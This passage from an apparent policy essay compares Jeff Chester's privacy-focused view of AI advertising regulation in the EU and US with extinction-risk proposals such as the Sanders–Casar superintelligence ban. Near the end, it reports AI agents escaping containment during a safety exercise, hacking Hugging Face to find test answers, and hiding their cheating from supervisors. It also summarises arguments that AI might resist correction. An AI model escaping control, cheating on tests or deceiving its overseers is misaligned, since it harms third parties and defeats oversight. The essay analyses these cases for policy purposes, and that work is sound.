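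The DSA also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. On 3 December 2026 the Commission applied this duty to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which use AI-generated images of public figures. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had neither assessed the risk properly nor done enough to reduce it. Meta can still contest the finding, which could lead to a fine of up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover. The case concerns fraud, and the Commission would find it harder to show that lawful personalised advertising poses a comparable risk.

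The AI Act looks closest to what Kopp wants, but its ban is narrow. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It might cover a chatbot that pushed a gambling addict towards another bet, but almost certainly not one that persuaded a teenager to buy make-up she didn't need. The Act's preamble also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

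Since August 2026, the Act has also required providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, as TechRepublic's *Meta's Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* (2026) explains. This duty does not require providers to disclose who paid for the answer.

### Meta's chatbot advertising in the EU

Meta's use of AI chats for advertising, which Chester and his American allies asked the FTC to stop, is a good test of what European law changes. Meta (2025) announced the practice only for "most regions", though it hoped to offer it everywhere soon. It "initially" left out the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea, according to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025) in *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*. Naidu (2026) found in *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* that the exclusion still stood in January, and Meta does not appear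 to have introduced the practice in the EU since. In June, Meta also left Europe out of a plan to use outside data for its AI and feeds, though only "for now", according to Punto Informatico's *Meta usa i dati esterni per l'AI e il feed*.

Meta gave no reason for the exclusion in its announcement, but the law is the most likely one. All three places have privacy laws that put more weight on consent than American federal law does. The EU also has the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which requires the largest platforms to get consent before combining personal data across certain services. They must offer anyone who refuses an equivalent but less personalised service. Meta would find it hard to comply with that rule if it used chatbot data for advertising on Instagram with no opt-out.

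The comparison supports Chester only up to a point. Meta told EU users in April 2025 that it would train its models on their questions to Meta AI. Users could object by filling in a form, according to Cyprus Mail's *Meta to use public posts, AI interactions to train models in EU* (2025). EU law also does not prohibit advertising in chatbots. OpenAI was about to extend advertising in ChatGPT across Europe in August 2026, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026).

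If Meta brings chat-based advertising to the EU, the design of the consent screen will matter a great deal. In November 2023, Meta made Facebook and Instagram users choose between accepting full tracking and paying a subscription. It added a third option, with less personalised advertising, in November 2024. In April 2025, the Commission found that the original choice had breached the DMA and fined Meta €200 million. Meta revised the screens again in January 2026. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) treats the January version as the first effective choice of this kind on Meta's social networks.

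BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) argues that the new screens still break the law. Users first choose between paying and seeing advertisements, and only those who choose advertisements reach the less personalised option, which interrupts their browsing with advertising breaks. BEUC reasonably points out that having less data does not force Meta to add breaks. Its claim that most users never reached the equivalent choice in the previous version is plausible, but BEUC inferred it from the design and gave no usage figures.

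### How well the GDPR has worked

The evidence on tracking is less favorable to the GDPR than Chester's 2018 letters would suggest. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 websites. A week after the GDPR took effect, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology companies, such as advertising and analytics firms, for EU visitors. Concentration among those companies rose by 17 percent, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had faded overall by the end of 2018, though the effect lasted among advertising companies.

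Guy Aridor, Yeon-Koo Che and Tobias Salz found in *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (2023) that a company collecting data for travel websites observed 12.5 percent fewer consumers after the GDPR, evidently because some people used their new right to refuse. However, the company could track the remaining consumers for longer, which made them more valuable to advertisers.

Other economists have found costs to business. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman, in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (2018), estimated that the number of weekly venture deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent relative to the United States, and that the average deal shrank by 39.6 percent. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to exit, and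 found that the arrival of new apps fell by half.

These costs are serious, though the investment study covered only the first few months and none of the four studies put a value on the privacy people gained. The early rise in market concentration is more awkward for Chester, because he wants privacy law to weaken Google and Meta. A rule that applies to every company can favour those with the most lawyers and the most users to ask for consent.

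Chester's allies blame poor enforcement for much of the disappointment. The Austrian privacy group noyb complained about Facebook's legal ground for personalised advertising on the day the GDPR took effect. Ireland's regulator, which supervises Meta, did not fine the company until January 2023. It imposed €390 million after its European counterparts overruled its more lenient draft. Meta then switched to another legal ground, and asked for consent only after the court ruling that July and further pressure from regulators. In *Data Protection Day* (2025), noyb calculated that only 1.3 percent of cases before national authorities had ended in a fine. Not every complaint deserves a fine, but more than four years is a long time to settle whether a company's central business practice is legal.

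### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission drew a different lesson from the GDPR's first years. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital laws, which it said would save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029. Mert Demirer and colleagues provided some evidence of the burden in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), where they estimated that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European firms by about 20 percent.

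Chester attacked the package before the Commission published it. On 11 November, he asked why the EU was undermining its citizens' privacy and "bending knee" to the big technology companies. A week later, he wrote that the EU was "about to trash its digital human rights legacy". He quoted a trade publication's prediction that the changes would speed up AI-driven targeting.

He also circulated TACD's *Streamlining or deregulation?*, which warned on 14 November that the changes could narrow the definitions of personal and sensitive data, remove the need for consent to cookies, and let companies train AI on personal data without consent. TACD asked the Commission to halt any weakening of the law and enforce the existing rules. Another 127 organisations signed a similar protest, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*.

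These critics were responding to leaked drafts, and the published proposal was milder. The Commission dropped the narrower definition of sensitive data and kept consent as the general rule for advertising cookies. But it still proposed letting AI developers rely on legitimate interest to process personal data, as TACD had feared.

It also kept a change to the definition of personal data. Information would count as personal for a company only if that company could reasonably identify the person, which Clifford Chance's *All aboard the Digital Omnibus?* (2025) calls a "subjective, entity-driven approach". An advertising firm that holds a device's browsing history but no name might then argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. The change could also weaken the DSA, because its advertising bans use the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers only personal data. The Commission says it is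 codifying recent court rulings, but EU data protection authorities replied in February 2026 that the change goes further than those rulings.

The economic case is also in dispute. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimate one-sided and doubts that looser rules would mainly help European companies in markets that foreign firms dominate. EESC's *Digital Omnibus*, from the EU's advisory committee of employers, unions and civil-society groups, reports the opposite complaint from some businesses, that the package does not bring the relief companies had hoped for.

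The EU has so far adopted only the AI part. The amendments to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay matters little for most chatbot advertising because the Act does not class it as high-risk, though systems that target job advertisements are high-risk. The ban on manipulative systems remains in force. The GDPR changes are in a separate proposal, which the European Parliament and the member states would have to approve.

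### Data transfers and the FTC

The American events that worry Chester have also created a legal problem in Europe. Companies may send personal data freely from the EU to another country if the Commission decides that the country protects the data to an essentially equivalent standard. Its decision on the United States relies partly on the FTC being an independent enforcer. After the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire FTC commissioners, TACD (2026) wrote to the Commission on 9 July that its US decision "cannot be maintained" without an independent FTC. TACD asked the Commission to reassess the decision and revoke it if necessary. Myrstad signed the letter with Susan Weinstock of the Consumer Federation of America.

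The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, shares the concern. In a letter of 31 July, EDPB (2026) pointed out that the Commission's decision explicitly relies on limits, which no longer exist, on the president's power to remove commissioners. An EU court upheld the arrangement in September 2025, but before the Supreme Court's ruling.

Revoking the decision would put pressure on Washington and on American technology companies, which depend on these transfers, but it would do less to limit advertising. The Court of Justice struck down earlier arrangements in 2015 and 2020, and each time companies kept sending data to the United States under standard contracts.

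## How does his view of AI risk differ from that of people who fear extinction?

Chester has ranked the risks of AI only in passing. On 12 November 2025, in response to a deal that put the AI search engine Perplexity inside Snapchat, he posted that one of generative AI's greatest risks is its "already core role in commercial surveillance marketing". He said this role threatens consumers, privacy and health. Twelve days later he urged a consortium of universities to focus on "real & growing risks" and to warn about what generative AI will do to democracy and consumer protection.

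Chester spoke of "real" risks to contrast them with AI's "opportunities", in response to a University of Texas list of its benefits. He wasn't implying that extinction risk is imaginary, as critics of extinction talk often do when they use the phrase. He does not appear to have said anything in public about human extinction, superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities) or a pause in AI development. Specialist campaigners often say little outside their field, so his silence doesn't show that he dismisses those fears. His record shows only that he has different priorities. His other posts that month were about AI-written scam messages, a ChatGPT-powered teddy bear and the marketing of ultra-processed food.

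### What people who fear extinction want

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, included leading AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They wanted to make it easier to discuss the most severe risks openly. They did not propose a law, ask any agency to act, or say how extinction compares with lost privacy or discrimination.

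Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, describe two ways in which AI might cause extinction. People might misuse it or have an accident with it, for instance by designing a pathogen, or they might lose control of it. Developers find it hard to specify exactly what they want, so a capable system may pursue something slightly different. Gaining resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so the system has a reason to resist correction. If it can also improve its own abilities, people may be unable to stop it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls this outcome "very unlikely and speculative" and doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

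In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill based on these fears, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations. Companies would then need a federal charter to build or sell such systems, and the worst violations could bring 20 years in prison.

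| | Chester and CDD | Sanders and Casar |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Manipulation, lost privacy, discrimination, damage to health and finances | Loss of human control, weapons that kill millions, extinction |
| Cause | Companies that profit from tracking and persuasion | AI that escapes control, and companies racing to build it |
| Evidence | Product announcements, audits of advertising software, persuasion experiments | Incidents during testing, executives' own warnings |
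| Who should act | The FTC, Congress, the states and European regulators | Congress, a new federal department and other governments |
| Remedy | Limits on data and targeting, bans on some advertising | A ban on superintelligence, a pause, approval before release |

The two programmes differ most on the cause of harm. Chester mainly fears AI that does what its owner wants, because an advertising system that sells more is a success for the company, whereas Sanders and Casar mainly fear AI that its owner cannot control. Better engineering might therefore reduce Sanders and Casar's worry but increase Chester's, since a company with full control of its chatbot could also make it very good at selling.

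Chester has better evidence than people who fear extinction, because companies announce the practice he objects to, but there is little evidence that the practice does lasting harm. Human extinction has no precedent, so people who fear it have to reason from theory and from smaller failures. They argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies drastic action.

Both programmes also depend on the president. Chester fears that the FTC will no longer act against companies the White House favours. A cabinet department would be no more independent of the president. President Trump has repeatedly opposed what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

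### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many people who share Chester's concerns go further than he has, arguing that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does. They include Privacy International, a London campaign group, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who in 2023 called such talk a diversion by people who had invested heavily in AI companies.

Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls chief executives' apocalyptic warnings a "misdirection play" that obscures their reluctance to regulate themselves and helps them put off government oversight. Barrett writes that if Dario Amodei of Anthropic believes AI development should slow down, he can slow down his own company. Barrett doesn't dismiss the danger, but he thinks the way to deal with extreme fears is to regulate present dangers such as cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud,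 partly to prepare for more drastic measures later. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), of the German digital-rights group AlgorithmWatch, also take long-term risks seriously but object to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models already need governing.

The argument from motive is weaker than it seems. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), employees of AI companies endorsed the Sanders bill, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who spoke for himself. Their support for banning their industry's main ambition is hard to explain as marketing. The distraction argument can also serve companies. Nick Clegg used a version of it when he was president of global affairs at Meta, the company that CDD and its allies most often ask regulators to restrain.

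A better test is whether talk of extinction has displaced attention to present problems. Swoboda and colleagues break the claim that it has into four supposed effects: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, public debate staying on the future, and politicians writing laws for systems that do not yet exist. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the investment boom, and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They add that more investment could pay for work on present problems. Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but critics have indeed mostly asserted the causal link without testing it.

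Events in 2023 mostly support the view that people can attend to both extinction risk and AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the extinction statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The same week, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. People searched Google for algorithmic bias and for well-known AI ethics researchers about as often, or more often, after extinction reached the news. The British government's AI Safety Summit is a counterexample, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction.

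Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025) by showing news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three survey experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more to begin with.

This evidence doesn't show what happens in a legislature. Although survey respondents can worry about two things at once, those concerns may still compete for a congressional committee's limited number of hearings. The search figures are also hard to interpret because ChatGPT was increasing interest in every AI topic at the time. Most of the evidence predates 2026, when fear of extinction became a much bigger political issue.

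More recent signs are mixed. Marwick (2026), in *A New Agenda for Tech Regulation Beyond AI*, asked technology-policy scholars and advocates after the November elections what they wanted from lawmakers. Many still put a comprehensive privacy law first, but these are specialists' wishes, and Congress may choose differently. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), Casar wants the new Congress to prioritize a short bill against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

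The history of privacy legislation counts against the distraction argument. The federal privacy bill that came closest to passing stalled in 2022, before ChatGPT and the extinction statement. Talk of extinction may make his task harder now, but it can't explain the decades of failure that came before.

### What Chester's programme would miss

In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's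 office, says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Anthropic and Meta also acknowledged that their models had hacked into other companies' systems.

The FTC could try to bring a case like this under Section 5. It has long treated careless data security as an unfair practice, and a federal appeals court accepted that approach in a 2015 case against the hotel group Wyndham. By analogy, a company that tests hacking agents without proper containment puts the customers of other companies at risk. Those customers can't avoid the risk and don't benefit from the poor containment.

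The FTC would have difficulty proving injury. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and the FTC would need to show that they harmed consumers or were likely to, for instance by exposing personal records. A deception case would need a misleading statement to consumers, such as a promise that all tests took place in isolation. If the FTC won, it would probably get an order requiring better containment, not a fine, and the order would come only after a break-in had happened.

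Privacy law would help only if the agents accessed personal data. Under the GDPR, the hacked company might then have to report a breach, and the AI company would need a legal basis for any personal data it had obtained. If the agents took only test answers or computer code, the GDPR would not apply. Kopp's four legislative principles would not cover the incident either, because they concern commercial influence. The federal statute against hacking is the most obvious law to apply, but it generally requires intent, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to leave the test.

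Governments could adopt everything Chester asks for and still have no rule that requires a company to contain a dangerous model before testing it. This is a limit on his programme's scope rather than a mistake in it, because he never offered it as a defence against runaway AI.

### What a ban on superintelligence would miss

The Sanders bill deals with the break-ins directly. The new department would monitor the most advanced systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

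The sponsors' summary does not mention advertising or privacy. A chatbot that recommends a makeup foundation because the brand paid for it is not superintelligent, and Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems. In principle, OpenAI could comply with the ban and keep selling advertising in ChatGPT.

The bill might disrupt that business by accident. It would also ban any system with even one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to hack or to automate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can do both, so the libertarian magazine Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI already in use. Reason opposes the bill, but it bases this argument on the bill's text and the sponsors' press release. If Reason is right, companies would have to withdraw their strongest chatbots, and the advertising in them would disappear for a while.

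It would probably return in weaker models, since a shopping assistant does not need to be able to hack. Companies could still train those models to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in their experiments, without building anything close to superintelligence.

Another of the six traits is the capacity to deceive humans, according to Roll Call. If that included a chatbot concealing a paid recommendation, the bill would ban almost all models that can write, because nearly any of them can write something misleading. That would be contrary to what Casar says he intends.

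Sanders treats the two sets of concerns as compatible. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed an AI safety law that protected privacy and civil rights as well as the future of humanity.

### Remedies that would serve both

Independent audits are the clearest common ground. Kopp wants outside auditors to test AI systems for commercial influence, and the Sanders bill would have the new department review models before their release. Both kinds of inspector would need access to the model, records of its training and logs of its use, but they would run different tests. An auditor checking for commercial influence might pose as a fifteen-year-old with acne and see whether the chatbot's advice changes when a brand pays. An auditor checking for loss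 of control might give an agent an impossible task in a sealed system and see whether it tries to get out.

One agency could arrange both kinds of test if it had enough skilled staff. Marwick's priorities include stronger regulatory agencies and access to company data for outside researchers. If staff were scarce, the two kinds of test would compete for the same people, and the distraction argument would have more force than it does in surveys of public opinion.

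CDD also wants companies to disclose what their systems optimise for. This would help Chester's cause more than it would help prevent a loss of control. People who fear losing control of advanced AI worry that a system will pursue something other than what its developers intended, or pursue the right goal by unacceptable means. OpenAI could have truthfully disclosed that it wanted its agents to complete their assignment, but readers would not have learned from this that the agents were about to break into Hugging Face.
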